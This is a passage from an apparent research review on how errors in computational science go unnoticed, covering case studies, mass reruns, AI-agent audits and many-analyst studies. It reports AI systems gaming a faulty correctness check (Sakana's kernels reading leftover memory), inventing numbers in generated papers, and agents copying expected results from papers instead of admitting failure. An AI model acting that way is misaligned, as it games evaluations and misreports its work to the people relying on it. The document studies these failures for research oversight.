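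Reinhart and Rogoff corrected "Growth in a Time of Debt" but did not retract it. The spreadsheet formula was plainly wrong, but economists can reasonably disagree about the weighting. The paper had appeared in a conference issue that did not go through the journal's usual refereeing, though a referee with only the text would probably have missed the formula error as well. The error lasted three years because nobody outside the project had seen the spreadsheet.

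### Geoffrey Chang's protein structures

In 2001, Geoffrey Chang, a crystallographer at the Scripps Research Institute, published the structure of MsbA, a bacterial transport protein. Crystallographers fire X-rays at a protein crystal and calculate the protein's shape from the pattern of reflections. The strength of the reflections alone does not distinguish a structure from its mirror image, so Chang's group used small differences between paired reflections to tell them apart. A program written in the lab swapped the two columns that held these pairs, which reversed the sign of every difference. The group then built its model into a mirror-image map.

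All the later steps ran normally. Protein helices nearly always turn the same way, so a mirror image would stand out in a detailed map, but this map's resolution was too coarse to make the problem obvious. The group later used the same program for other structures.

In September 2006, Roger Dawson and Kaspar Locher of ETH Zurich published the structure of a related protein, which looked very different from Chang's. Chang went back to the program and found the swapped columns. The group retracted three papers from *Science* that December, and two more from other journals. In a news report on the case, *A Scientist's Nightmare* (2006), Greg Miller described a biochemist who had struggled to publish results that contradicted the structures.

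The error lasted five years, longer than any other described here. A conflicting result from another laboratory showed that something was wrong, but outsiders never saw the script, and only Chang's group could find the cause. Rerunning the group's pipeline would only have reproduced the mirror image.

### The cancer microbiome

Poore, Knight and colleagues reported in *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (2020) that tumours contain distinctive mixtures of microbes. They used DNA sequences from about 18,000 samples in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection covering 33 types of cancer. Most of their machine-learning models could identify a cancer from its microbes with 95 to 100% accuracy. The study suggested that a blood test for microbial DNA might detect cancer, and it was key to the founding of the company Micronoma.

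The models depended partly on microbes that made no biological sense, because they were known only from oceans, plants or extreme environments. In *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023) therefore re-examined the counts that the original team had released and many of the original sequences, and found two separate errors.

The original team first removed sequences that matched the human genome, but this left at least a million human sequences in a typical sample. The team then compared the remaining sequences with a database that contained microbial genomes but not the human genome. Many genomes in such databases are unfinished drafts that contain stretches of human DNA by mistake, so human sequences matched bacterial genomes. In 156 bladder cancer samples, the original counts for *Streptococcus* averaged 560,000 per sample, and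 the reanalysis found 36.

Gihawi and colleagues then reproduced the error in one bladder tumour. They got 1.4 million matches when they compared its sequences with all the *Streptococcus* genomes available in 2016, but only about 11,000 remained after they added the human genome to the same database.

The second error came from normalisation, which adjusts the counts for differences between laboratories and sequencing machines. It gave samples of the same cancer type similar values even when the original counts contained no information. Only one of the 17,625 samples in the count table contained any trace of the virus *Hepandensovirus*. After normalisation, 71 of the 79 samples of adrenocortical carcinoma, a cancer of the adrenal gland, had exactly the same value for this virus, 3.078874655. Only 77 samples of any other kind had a value that low, so a model could use the value to identify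 this cancer.

This is a form of data leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the model before the final evaluation and inflates the result. Testing the model on samples it has not seen is the usual safeguard, but it does not help when those held-out samples carry the same artificial values. A reviewer would have seen excellent accuracy on held-out data, while the column of zeros that had become a column of identical decimals was visible only in the data files.

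Gihawi and colleagues posted a first version of their analysis in July 2023, more than three years after the original paper. *Nature* retracted the original on 26 June 2024, when it had 610 citations, as Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article* (2024) reported. At least a dozen other studies had used the faulty counts, according to *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples*. One journal attached an *Expression of Concern* (2024) to a paper on microbes in adrenocortical carcinoma, the cancer in the *Hepandensovirus* example.

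The original team stood by its conclusions. In *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*, published before the retraction, the team argued that an independent, carefully decontaminated set of samples had confirmed them. Knight later said that the retraction was warranted but that the main conclusions were true, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science*.

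Later evidence is mostly against the reported links between microbes and cancer. A 2025 study of 5,734 samples found few such links, according to ecancer's *In extensive sequencing study scientists find few links between cancer and microbiome*. The study is not fully independent, because Steven Salzberg, who speaks for it, was also among the original critics. *Retraction Note*, by Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin, is harder to dismiss. They had used the faulty data to predict how patients would respond to drugs, and they retracted their paper after an updated pipeline failed to reproduce its results.

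### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

On 20 February 2025 the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI released an agent system that writes kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics processors. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reports the system's results on KernelBench, which has 250 tasks that each come with a reference program written in PyTorch. The system produced a kernel at least as fast as the reference on 186 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 times. The reported speedup was 50 times or more for a few operations. Sakana also released about 30,000 kernels, of which about 17,000 had passed a test for correct output.

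A Twitter user called main_horse tried some of the kernels and found that the test was faulty. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported on 24 February that some kernels had avoided the correctness check through a memory problem in the evaluation code. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a common trick of this kind, in which the kernel does nothing and the evaluation code reads its output from memory that an earlier computation used. If the correct answer is still there, the kernel passes with an extremely fast time.

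The system generated many kernels, kept the fast ones that passed, and used them as examples for the next round. This kind of search can find flaws in the test as well as real improvements. The largest speedups are the most suspect, because an empty kernel can easily run faster than one that does the computation.

Sakana apologised within days and said that the system had also found other exploits. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* reproduces the statement. In the amended paper, Sakana thanks main_horse and says the memory exploit occurred in "a small percentage of cases", without giving an exact figure.

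Besides the memory exploit, the benchmark itself had problems, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had already flagged about 40 KernelBench tasks as flawed. Sakana's team knew that METR had filtered the tasks but used the full set to keep its results comparable with earlier ones. Seven months later, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a newer version of the system on 200 of the tasks. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* reports an average speedup of 3.13 times on all 200 and 1.49 times without the flawed ones. Some kernels had appeared to be 50 to 120 times faster only because they exploited loopholes.

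The original kernels are still in use. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) used them as a comparison on 59 tasks. For each task, the researchers took Sakana's fastest supposedly correct kernel, checked it for cheating, and moved on to the next-fastest if they found any.

### The AI Scientist

Sakana had released another system, The AI Scientist, in 2024. It proposes research ideas, edits and runs experiment code, writes up the results and reviews the finished paper. The company put the cost at about $15 per paper. For *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran the system themselves, so they had its code and outputs as well as its papers. They asked it to reduce the energy used by recommender systems, which suggest films or products. They gave it two ideas and a working experiment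 on a dataset of film ratings, and it added ten ideas of its own.

Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. The other seven became papers of six to eight pages, and four of these contained wrong or invented numbers. Beel and colleagues count wrong and invented numbers together, so some of them may have come from a real run and ended up in the wrong place.

In one experiment, the system was supposed to test a lower-energy form of cross-validation, which estimates a model's accuracy by repeatedly training it on part of the data and testing it on the rest. It was meant to compare two, three, four and five repetitions, but the code used two every time. The system also failed to rerun the standard method for comparison. The lower-energy method appeared to perform better than the standard one, which Beel and colleagues call impossible because the method can save energy but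 cannot improve performance. A specialist could have doubted this conclusion from the paper alone, but would have needed the code to find the cause.

Another paper presented an algorithm as energy-efficient because training time fell from 116 to 115 seconds, although memory use rose. The papers gave no confidence intervals or p-values, so a reader could not tell whether the one-second difference was more than random variation.

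The system's built-in reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers, but it did not notice the flawed results or even that sections were missing. It often objected instead that the research used only one small dataset, a limit that Beel and colleagues had imposed. It also rejected nine of ten papers by human authors, half of which human reviewers had accepted, so a rejection from it meant little. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) explain such failures more generally in *From Fluent to Verifiable*. An AI reviewer often works from the same evidence as the AI author, so it can check whether the paper is consistent but not whether an earlier step went wrong.

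Beel and colleagues thought an undergraduate might pass a course with one of these papers if the instructor did not look at the code. They recommend that AI-generated studies come with logs that include the original prompts, intermediate code changes and abandoned runs. They used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is far behind current models, and other researchers have since run controlled tests on the system's successor. The failure rates are therefore a poor guide to what agents do today, but a setting stuck at one value would be just as hard to see in a paper by a newer model.

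### What case reports can establish

| Case | Hidden fault | What exposed it | Time until a public challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duke signatures | Shifted gene lists, reversed labels, duplicate samples | The authors' posted files, compared with public data | About 1 year |
| Reinhart–Rogoff | Formula that skipped five countries, missing years | The authors' spreadsheet | About 3 years |
| Chang's structures | Two swapped columns | A conflicting structure from another laboratory | 5 years |
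| Cancer microbiome | Human DNA counted as bacterial, normalisation that marked cancer types | Implausible species, then the released counts and sequences | Over 3 years |
| CUDA Engineer | Correctness test that kernels could bypass | The released kernels | Days |
| The AI Scientist | Wrong settings, missing baseline, wrong numbers | Code and outputs from the evaluators' own runs | Does not apply, since the evaluators generated the papers |

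Most of the errors in these cases were simple. The programs containing them ran without error messages and gave results that the authors had reason to welcome, which helps explain why the errors went unnoticed. The clue was often a detail that did not fit, such as an ocean microbe in a tumour or a resistant cell line in the sensitive group. Tracing the clue to its cause required the data, the code or the spreadsheet.

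Baggerly and Coombes concluded from their experience that the most common errors are simple. The published cases cannot confirm this, because simple errors are also the easiest for an outsider to prove. For example, it is easier to show conclusively that a column was swapped than that the control variables were poorly chosen.

Case reports also cannot show how often errors happen, because undetected errors produce no reports. Suppose outsiders recheck one paper in 200, chosen at random, and find half of the serious errors in them. Ten published cases would then imply about 4,000 flawed papers. If outsiders recheck one paper in 20, the same ten cases would imply about 400. Nobody knows the real share of papers rechecked, and outsiders do not choose at random. They mostly recheck results that are famous, surprising or useful to them.

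For the same reason, we can't generalize from the CUDA Engineer, whose errors outsiders caught within days. Its claims were spectacular, and anyone with the right graphics processor could test the released kernels. A modest, plausible regression coefficient from an agent gives nobody a reason to check it. Unlike the other cases, Beel and colleagues' study examined every paper produced by the system it tested, not only the suspicious ones, and found four of the seven faulty. That is a real error rate, but only for seven papers from one outdated system. Estimating a rate for published research requires the same approach on a larger scale, with papers chosen before anyone knows whether they contain errors.

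## Mass reruns of published analyses

Several teams have rerun published analyses in bulk, with success rates from 26% to more than 85%. Much of this spread arises because some rates cover every paper in a sample and others cover only papers that came with data and code.

### Reruns by people

In 2011 the journal *Science* began requiring authors to share data and code on request. Stodden, Seiler and Ma (2018) tested the policy in *An empirical analysis of journal policy effectiveness for computational reproducibility*. They randomly sampled 204 papers published after the change and wrote to the authors when the material was not already online. They obtained data or code for 44% of the papers and judged 56 papers potentially reproducible, which ruled out the other 148 before anyone ran any code. They then attempted 22 of the 56 and reproduced all but one, so they estimated that 26% of the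 whole sample was reproducible.

In *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution*, Trisovic and colleagues (2022) automatically ran more than 9,000 files of R code in a clean software environment. Researchers had deposited the files in over 2,000 archives in the Harvard Dataverse, a public repository. At first, 74% of the files stopped with an error. Automatic repairs, such as correcting file paths, reduced the failures to 56%. A person could probably have fixed many of the remaining files quickly. However, a file passed if it ran to the end, whether or not its output matched the paper.

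SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, covered the social and behavioural sciences. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Miske and colleagues sampled 600 papers published between 2009 and 2018 and found available data for only 24%. They assessed 143 papers and reproduced the published result precisely for just over half. They reproduced it at least approximately for nearly three quarters, or about 105 papers, which is fewer than one in five of the 600 sampled.

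The highest rate comes from the Institute for Replication, which organises reruns in economics and political science. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2026) checked 110 papers from leading journals and found that more than 85% were fully reproducible. Leading journals in these two fields usually require authors to deposit data and code, which removes most of the obstacles that Stodden, Seiler and Ma met.

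### Why reruns fail

A rerun can fail because data or code are missing, because the software no longer works, or because the code runs but produces different numbers. Only different numbers are direct evidence against the published result. After the other failures, the reviewer still doesn't know whether the result is right.

Missing data are often the hardest problem to solve. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues tried to reproduce 30 highly cited AI studies but dropped eight because they could not realistically obtain the data or hardware. They fully reproduced six of the other 22 and partly reproduced five. They at least partly reproduced 86% of the studies that shared both code and data, but only 33% of those that shared data alone.

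Authors also share code that covers only part of the paper. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an AI agent compare 100 randomly sampled papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, with their code. The agent could retrieve code for 87 papers, but there were only eight for which it found the code behind every result it traced. It reported 609 discrepancies, mostly incomplete code and mismatches between the code and the paper's description. Eleven machine-learning researchers checked 120 of these and judged 1.7% incorrect and another 8.3% trivial. The agent raised few false alarms among those checked, but the check did not measure how many problems it missed.

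| Cause of failure | How often it occurred |
|---|---|
| Missing data | 76% of the 600 papers in the SCORE sample |
| Missing code | 13% of the NeurIPS papers had no retrievable code, and most of the rest lacked code for some results |
| Broken environment or script | 74% of the Dataverse R files at the first attempt, 56% after automatic repairs |
| Differing numbers | About a quarter of the SCORE papers that the team could assess did not match even approximately |

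Machine learning results also sometimes fail to reproduce when complete materials are available. According to *Can AI automate computational reproducibility?*, experts in a 2022 reproducibility challenge had the code and data but failed to reproduce over a third of the papers.

### Agents that run the authors' code

AI agents can repair many of the broken scripts that stopped the automatic test on the Dataverse. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents on 221 tasks, nearly all of which were to reproduce a published result. The agents were given the data and code from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the tasks right, and Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1%.

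These percentages measure how well the agents performed, not how reproducible the literature is. The researchers had run the original code by hand three times and kept only results that were the same each time. They also included ten tasks with missing data or code, where the correct answer was that nobody could reproduce the result.

If one wrong answer counts as a failure for the whole paper, Claude Code reproduced 78.0% of the papers and Codex 35.8%. Codex gave no answer on 17.8% of the tasks, often because an R package was missing or a script pointed to a folder on the author's computer. Claude Code fixed every such problem and always returned an answer, so its errors, on 6.6% of the tasks, were all wrong answers given without warning.

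An error rate of 6.6% is low for an assistant, but it would produce many false alarms if a journal used the agent to check published results. Suppose a journal checks 1,000 printed results, of which 50 do not match their code. If the agent flags all 50 and also gets 6.6% of the other 950 wrong, about 63 of its 113 flags will be false alarms. A person would have to look at each flag before writing to the authors.

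Alizadeh and colleagues then repeated the test with the published paper added to the files. Overall accuracy rose slightly, to 94.5% for Claude Code and 65.4% for Codex. Codex also finished more often, perhaps because the paper helped it work out which scripts to run and in what order. Without the paper, both agents had been right every time on the ten impossible tasks. When each agent attempted those tasks three times with the paper, Claude Code was wrong in 11 of 30 attempts (63.3% accuracy) and Codex in three (90.0%). The agents tended to take the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that they could not compute it.

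Ten tasks are too few to estimate this bias precisely, but its direction is a serious problem for reviewers. An agent that has read the paper is most likely to report a false match when the archive is incomplete, which is when a reviewer most needs an accurate report. It would be safer if the agent produced its numbers first and a separate program compared them with the paper.

### Agents that rebuild the code from the paper

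In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues went further and withheld the original code to test whether a paper describes its methods completely enough for someone else to write the analysis again. They used 48 economics and political science papers that the Institute for Replication had classified as fully reproducible. The original archives averaged 5,324 lines of code.

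A language model first extracted a description of the methods from each paper, leaving out all results, and made a blank copy of every results table. An agent then received the description, the blank tables and the original data, and wrote a new program to fill in each table. In early versions of the system, agents that could see the published results often copied them, which supports what Alizadeh and colleagues found. Kohler and colleagues therefore blocked the agent's access to the paper and original code, and checked its programs for numbers it had typed in instead of computing.

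For the three best agents, the rebuilt coefficients had the same sign as the originals over 85% of the time and fell within the original 95% confidence interval over 70% of the time. Falling within the confidence interval is a generous standard when both analyses use the same data. In the minimum-wage example, the estimate of 2.97 employees with a p-value of 0.025 has an interval of roughly 0.4 to 5.6. A rebuilt analysis that gave 1.0 would pass, although an effect of that size would have quite different policy implications.

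Kohler and colleagues had another agent compare the two sets of code to find the causes of the mismatches. It attributed most of them to incomplete method descriptions in the papers, and fewer to agents that misread or ignored the descriptions. All 48 papers had passed a rerun of their own code, so a paper can be reproducible from its archive even if its text omits choices that change the results. Valid analyses of the same data can also differ, so a mismatch is not always a mistake.

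### The audits of ICML 2026

In July 2026 SAI, a company co-founded by the University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan, released an AI-agent audit of all 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Oral presentation is the conference's highest distinction, and the papers were selected from 23,918 submissions. According to *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, SAI's system downloaded the code, models and data, ran the experiments and compared the output with the paper claim by claim. A paper's score was the share of its checkable claims that the system reproduced.

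Of the 168 papers, 104 had public code. SAI completed 105 reproductions, and the press reports do not explain the difference. It reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers and more than 80% in eight. 机器之心 gives these numbers out of 105, while *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) gives them out of the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims, so the share of papers above 80% is either 7.6% or 8.7%. The 58 papers that 程 says could not be reproduced are the 92 minus the 34, and SAI may still have reproduced up to 40% of the claims in each.

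The median score was 28 to 30%. It rose to between 42% and 50% when SAI excluded experiments that it had not run, had stopped early or lacked the hardware for. Much of the low score therefore reflects the limits of the audit, not faults in the papers. The reports also give no error rate for SAI's agents. SAI's system had to work with whatever the authors had released, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues had selected archives known to work.

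Some of the faults are clear without an error rate. The main advantage one paper claimed for its method was that it trained only 0.77% of a base model's parameters (the numbers that training can adjust), but the released model had 6.31% trained. Another paper had a table of reliability scores from a judge model, but its code included neither the judge model nor any script that could produce the table. A reviewer with only the paper could not have found either problem.

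A larger and looser exercise began the same month. Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026) describes a public challenge in which participants picked papers, had coding agents test them claim by claim, and published logbooks for an automated judge to check. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers in 19 days. The judge accepted at least one claim as verified in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers (12%) were fully reproducible. At least one claim was falsified or contested in 23% of the papers.

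The judge often accepted contradictory results. One participant on Hugging Face counted 405 claims, in 240 papers, that were marked verified in one logbook and falsified in another, with the same model judging both. In one case, a mathematical statement covered values up to and including two thirds. One team found that it failed at exactly two thirds, while another tested only values up to 0.5. An experiment can support a claim in every case it covers and still miss the case where the claim is false, so "verified" means little unless the reader knows what the agent tested.

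Abid reports that some of the falsifications were also wrong, though authors confirmed several others and began corrections. Because participants chose the papers themselves, the percentages do not describe the conference as a whole.

### What cheaper reruns change

Automating reruns mainly saves labour. *AI Copilots for Reproducibility in Science* (2025) describes a system that reads a paper with its code and supplementary files and builds a notebook for rerunning the analysis. In feasibility tests, it cut the time needed from over 30 hours to about one. At that speed, a journal could rerun the analysis in every accepted paper that comes with data and code, instead of relying on a sceptical outsider to pick out the paper that needs checking. Brodeur and Barbarioli, in *The Replication Engine*, argue that language models can now set up the software and run the analysis in many scientific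 fields.

Outside agents still cannot use confidential data, so a trusted body with access has to rerun those analyses. Retired models are a newer obstacle. Four of the ICML oral papers depended on models that had gone offline, so nobody can repeat those experiments as published. Vadaliya points out in *Nine ways a paper tells you it won't reproduce* that a provider can also change a model without changing its name. The rerun then finishes normally but gives different numbers, and the reviewer cannot tell whether the paper was wrong or the model has changed. Saved outputs from the original model would let a reviewer check at least the later steps, such as the scoring and the statistics.

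Agents also do little to lower the price of computation. SAI estimated the cost of fully rerunning each paper at Google Cloud's public prices. The median was about $8,900, 17 of the 105 papers would cost more than $100,000, and the most expensive would cost nearly $2.2 million. Studies that evaluate AI agents can be costly too. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the cost of one leaderboard, with nine models and nine benchmarks, at $40,000. Saving 29 hours of a researcher's time does little to make such reruns affordable for a journal, so the most expensive results will probably remain the least checked.

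### Reproducible but wrong

A rerun repeats the mistakes in the original analysis. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman give an example in *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (2009), adapted here to patients and genes. Suppose a dataset has 50 patients, half of them ill, and 5,000 gene measurements that are random noise. No method can predict illness from these genes with more than 50% accuracy in the long run.

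The analyst picks the 100 genes that correlate most strongly with illness across all 50 patients. With so many genes, some will correlate with it by chance. The analyst then tests a simple prediction method by cross-validation, hiding some of the patients in each round. In the textbook's simulations, the method appeared to be 97% accurate on average. But the analyst had already used the hidden patients' data to choose the genes, which is a case of data leakage. If the analyst chose the genes again in each round without the hidden patients, accuracy would fall to about 50%.

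Anyone with the data, the script and the random seed will get the same 97%. The error is in the order of two steps. A reviewer can find it by reading the code, but not by rerunning the code and checking that the output matches. A selected result, such as the best of 26 minimum-wage regressions, also reproduces exactly.

In an Institute for Replication study, Brodeur and colleagues found coding errors in about a quarter of the 110 papers they examined, not counting minor problems such as missing packages. More than 85% of the papers were fully reproducible, so at least one in ten must have been reproducible and still contained a coding error. Some of these errors may have had little effect on the conclusions.

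Finding such errors requires someone, or some agent, to question what the code does. One confirmed problem from the Hugging Face challenge was an evaluation distorted by padding tokens, the filler that makes texts equally long for processing. Rerunning the evaluation would only have returned the distorted score. In *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams* (2025), Brodeur and colleagues randomly assigned researchers to check papers with different amounts of help from AI. Teams without AI found about one more major error each than teams that left most of the work to it. The AI systems used are now well out of date, so the gap may have narrowed or closed.

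SCORE also tested published claims on new data, and only about half of the studies replicated. That is well below the share of SCORE papers that passed an approximate rerun. The replication rate does not show how many of the reproducible results were false, because the two tests used different sets of papers and a replication can fail even when the original result is true, for example because the population differs.

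## Many-analyst studies of hidden choices

A rerun repeats only the analysis that a paper reports. To find out how much a result depends on that analysis, researchers can give the same data and question to many analysts who work separately. Because the data are identical, any differences in their answers must come from their choices or mistakes. The size of those differences indicates how much a reader of a single paper is missing. Albert Menkveld and colleagues, who ran such a study with 164 finance teams, call this spread the nonstandard error. The ordinary standard error covers only the uncertainty from sampling.

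### Human teams

For *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues gave 70 teams brain scans of 108 people who had made decisions involving risk. Each team answered nine yes-or-no questions about whether activity in a brain region was significantly related to a feature of the task, such as the size of a possible loss. No two teams used the same pipeline. On one question 84% of the teams reported a significant result, and on three others only about 6% did. On the remaining five, 21% to 37% did, so the published answer would have depended on which team wrote the paper.

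Some teams disagreed even though their statistical maps of the brain were very similar at an intermediate stage. Late steps, such as setting the threshold for significance or drawing the borders of a region, can change a team's answer from yes to no. When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues combined the maps from all the teams, they found significant agreement about which regions were active. They also let researchers in the field bet on the results. The bettors overestimated how many teams would report significant findings, even when they had analysed the data themselves, so an expert reviewer's intuition may be a poor guide to how much results vary between teams.

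Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, tried to explain the spread. They asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, a question that Gunsilius and colleagues later gave to AI agents. The teams received survey data from 31 countries and submitted a plan before running their models. Everyone who finished became a co-author whatever the result, so nobody had a reason to look for a striking one.

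The teams produced 1,253 estimates. About a quarter were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts. Another 17% were significantly positive, and the rest were not significantly different from zero. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, so there were 89 conclusions in all. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and said in 12 that the data could not test it.

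Breznau and colleagues recorded every modelling decision they could identify and analysed the 107 that at least three teams shared. The research design explained only 2.6% of the variance in the estimates. The researchers' expertise and prior beliefs explained at most another 1.2%, and about 95% remained unexplained. An ordinary methods section lists far fewer than 107 decisions, so a reviewer is unlikely to be able to predict from it how the unlisted ones affected the result.

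The 2.6% may understate how much modelling choices matter, because the effect of one choice often depends on several others, and 71 teams with numerical results are too few to estimate many combinations. Even in a simulation of 2,304 models that differed only in how the researchers had specified them, 23 decisions explained just over 16% of the variance.

Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the teams were testing several hypotheses at once. The survey asked about six policy areas, from pensions to housing, and support for one need not rise or fall with support for another. Much of the variation was between estimates from the same team, and most estimates were close to zero. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to imitate a common situation in social science, in which researchers have a hypothesis and some data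 that seem suitable for testing it, rather than find the best possible test.

Engzell's objection helps reviewers because it separates two causes of spread. A reviewer can see from the paper that a question is vague and ask the authors to say exactly what they are estimating. Disagreement that persists after the question is made precise is much harder to see from the paper alone.

### AI agents as analysts

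Menkveld and colleagues estimated that their human study took about 27 person-years. *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) reports a similar study that used 150 Claude Code agents and cost $1,558. The agents received ten years of trading records for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index, and tested whether six properties of its market had changed. These included the quoted spread (the gap between the best buying and selling prices), the realised spread (the part of trading costs that dealers keep) and price impact (how far trades move the price).

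The table shows the agents' first, independent estimates. The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the estimates, from the 25th to the 75th percentile.

| Property | Median estimate (% a year) | Interquartile range (points) | Most influential choice | Variance it explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted spread | −6.2 | 0.4 | Logarithms or raw values | 88% |
| Volatility | 3.1 | 0.5 | Logarithms or raw values | 21% |
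| Market efficiency | −0.1 | 2.4 | Absolute or signed values | 17% |
| Realised spread | 4.8 | 5.3 | How to weight trades | 14% |
| Price impact | −10.3 | 10.3 | Which measure to use | 62% |
| Trading volume | 5.8 | 10.7 | Dollars or shares | 95% |

All 150 agents found that the quoted spread had fallen, and largely agreed on how fast. The 90 agents that measured trading volume in dollars found growth of about 6.1% a year, while the 60 that counted shares found a decline of about 4.6%. Both answers are correct, because the price of the fund roughly doubled over the decade. Readers of a paper would normally learn which measure it used, but not that the other one gives the opposite sign.

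A single recorded choice explained nearly all the variance in trading volume, whereas the 107 decisions in the immigration study explained very little. Agents vary less than people do, which makes their disagreements easier to trace. All 150 agents fitted a linear time trend. In the study by Menkveld and colleagues, 58% of the human teams used relative changes from one period to the next, a method no agent chose. The agents were instructed to report an average change per year, which may have encouraged them to fit trend lines.

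The choice of method also varied by model. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents running Sonnet 4.6 used autocorrelation (whether one price change predicts the next), while every agent running Opus 4.6 used variance ratios, which compare price movements over short and long periods. In a follow-up with 35 Codex agents from OpenAI, 34 measured volume in shares, and the interquartile range for volume fell from 10.7 points to 1.7. A reviewer who had used only Codex would therefore have seen near-consensus, even though the sign of the result depends on how volume is measured.

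Gao and Xiao then gave each agent written reviews from two other AI models and let it revise its work. In the revision, 42% of the agents changed a measure, but the spread of estimates stayed about the same. Gao and Xiao then showed every agent the five top-rated reports. The estimates for some properties converged sharply, but mostly because the agents copied. On trading volume, where the five reports disagreed, 78 of the 90 agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars. Agreement between agents that have read each other's work is therefore weak evidence, and a reviewer who uses several agents should keep them apart. Gao and Xiao put each agent in a separate container after agents in trial runs had read one another's files.

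### Prompts and invalid runs

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, told every agent exactly which quantity to estimate, which removes much of the vagueness that Engzell criticised. They ran four models with five prompts on three datasets, for a total of 4,946 runs. The conclusions still varied widely. One task asked whether people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their declared ideology more closely, and the valid estimates ranged from negative to positive.

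The prompt had a large effect on the conclusions. The share of runs that declared the hypothesis supported differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between the most sceptical prompt and one that told the agent to find support. Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made a modest difference. The choice of model also shifted the conclusions substantially on two of the datasets when the prompt was the same. Few readers of a paper can see the prompt, and Bertran and colleagues argue that authors should publish it along with the code and data.

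Some of the spread came from faulty analyses. In pilot runs, agents had invented results or recalled a published finding instead of analysing the data. Bertran and colleagues therefore had another model read the full transcript of every run and reject those with faults such as estimating the wrong quantity. It rejected 33% of all runs, including 18% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 48% of those by Qwen3 Coder. The rejection rate was 21 to 23% under the neutral, sceptical and optimistic prompts, but over 50% under the two prompts that pushed for a supportive result. Removing the rejected runs reduced the gap between prompts but did not eliminate it.

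The auditor was itself Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it may have been lenient towards analyses that resembled its own. It also missed some of the reports (under 1% of all runs) that had the direction of the effect backwards. The models date from 2025, and current ones probably fail less often. An audit is still necessary, because without one the spread of results mixes errors with reasonable disagreement. Human studies have the same problem. In the immigration study, the organisers checked every team's code, and some teams changed their results after learning of coding mistakes.

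### When a language model labels the data

Researchers increasingly use language models to create data as well as analyse it. A political scientist might have a model label the economic position of each passage in party manifestos, then run a regression to test whether Conservative manifestos are further to the right than Labour ones. The researcher must choose the model, the wording of the prompt, the temperature (how randomly the model picks its words) and a rule for turning its answers into categories. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) uses the term LLM hacking for cases where these choices lead to a wrong conclusion, whether or not anyone intended it.

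One study used 18 models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies, producing 13 million labels. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the models' labels and compared the conclusions with those from human labels. The conclusions were wrong for about 31% of the hypotheses with the most capable models and about half with small ones. Missed effects were more common than false positives. The error rate was highest for results close to the significance threshold, where it approached 70%.

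Among the models and the handful of prompts that Baumann and colleagues tried, at least one combination gave a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect, so a researcher who wanted a significant result could nearly always get one. For 68.3% of the true effects, some combination gave a significant result in the wrong direction. Prompt wording accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk, so no style of prompt was reliably safer. Changing the wording could still reverse an individual result.

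The error rates are measured against human labels, which can also be wrong. The models studied are no longer current, but even the most accurate ones led to wrong conclusions.

A rerun cannot detect this problem if the archive contains only the finished labels. A reviewer needs the original texts and a sample labelled by people. False positives occurred about 10% of the time with 100 human labels and no model labels, compared with 30 to 40% when researchers added model labels without a statistical correction. Corrections brought false positives down to the intended level but increased the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. A reviewer who has the texts can also relabel them with a different model and check whether the conclusion changes.

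### Reading a specification curve

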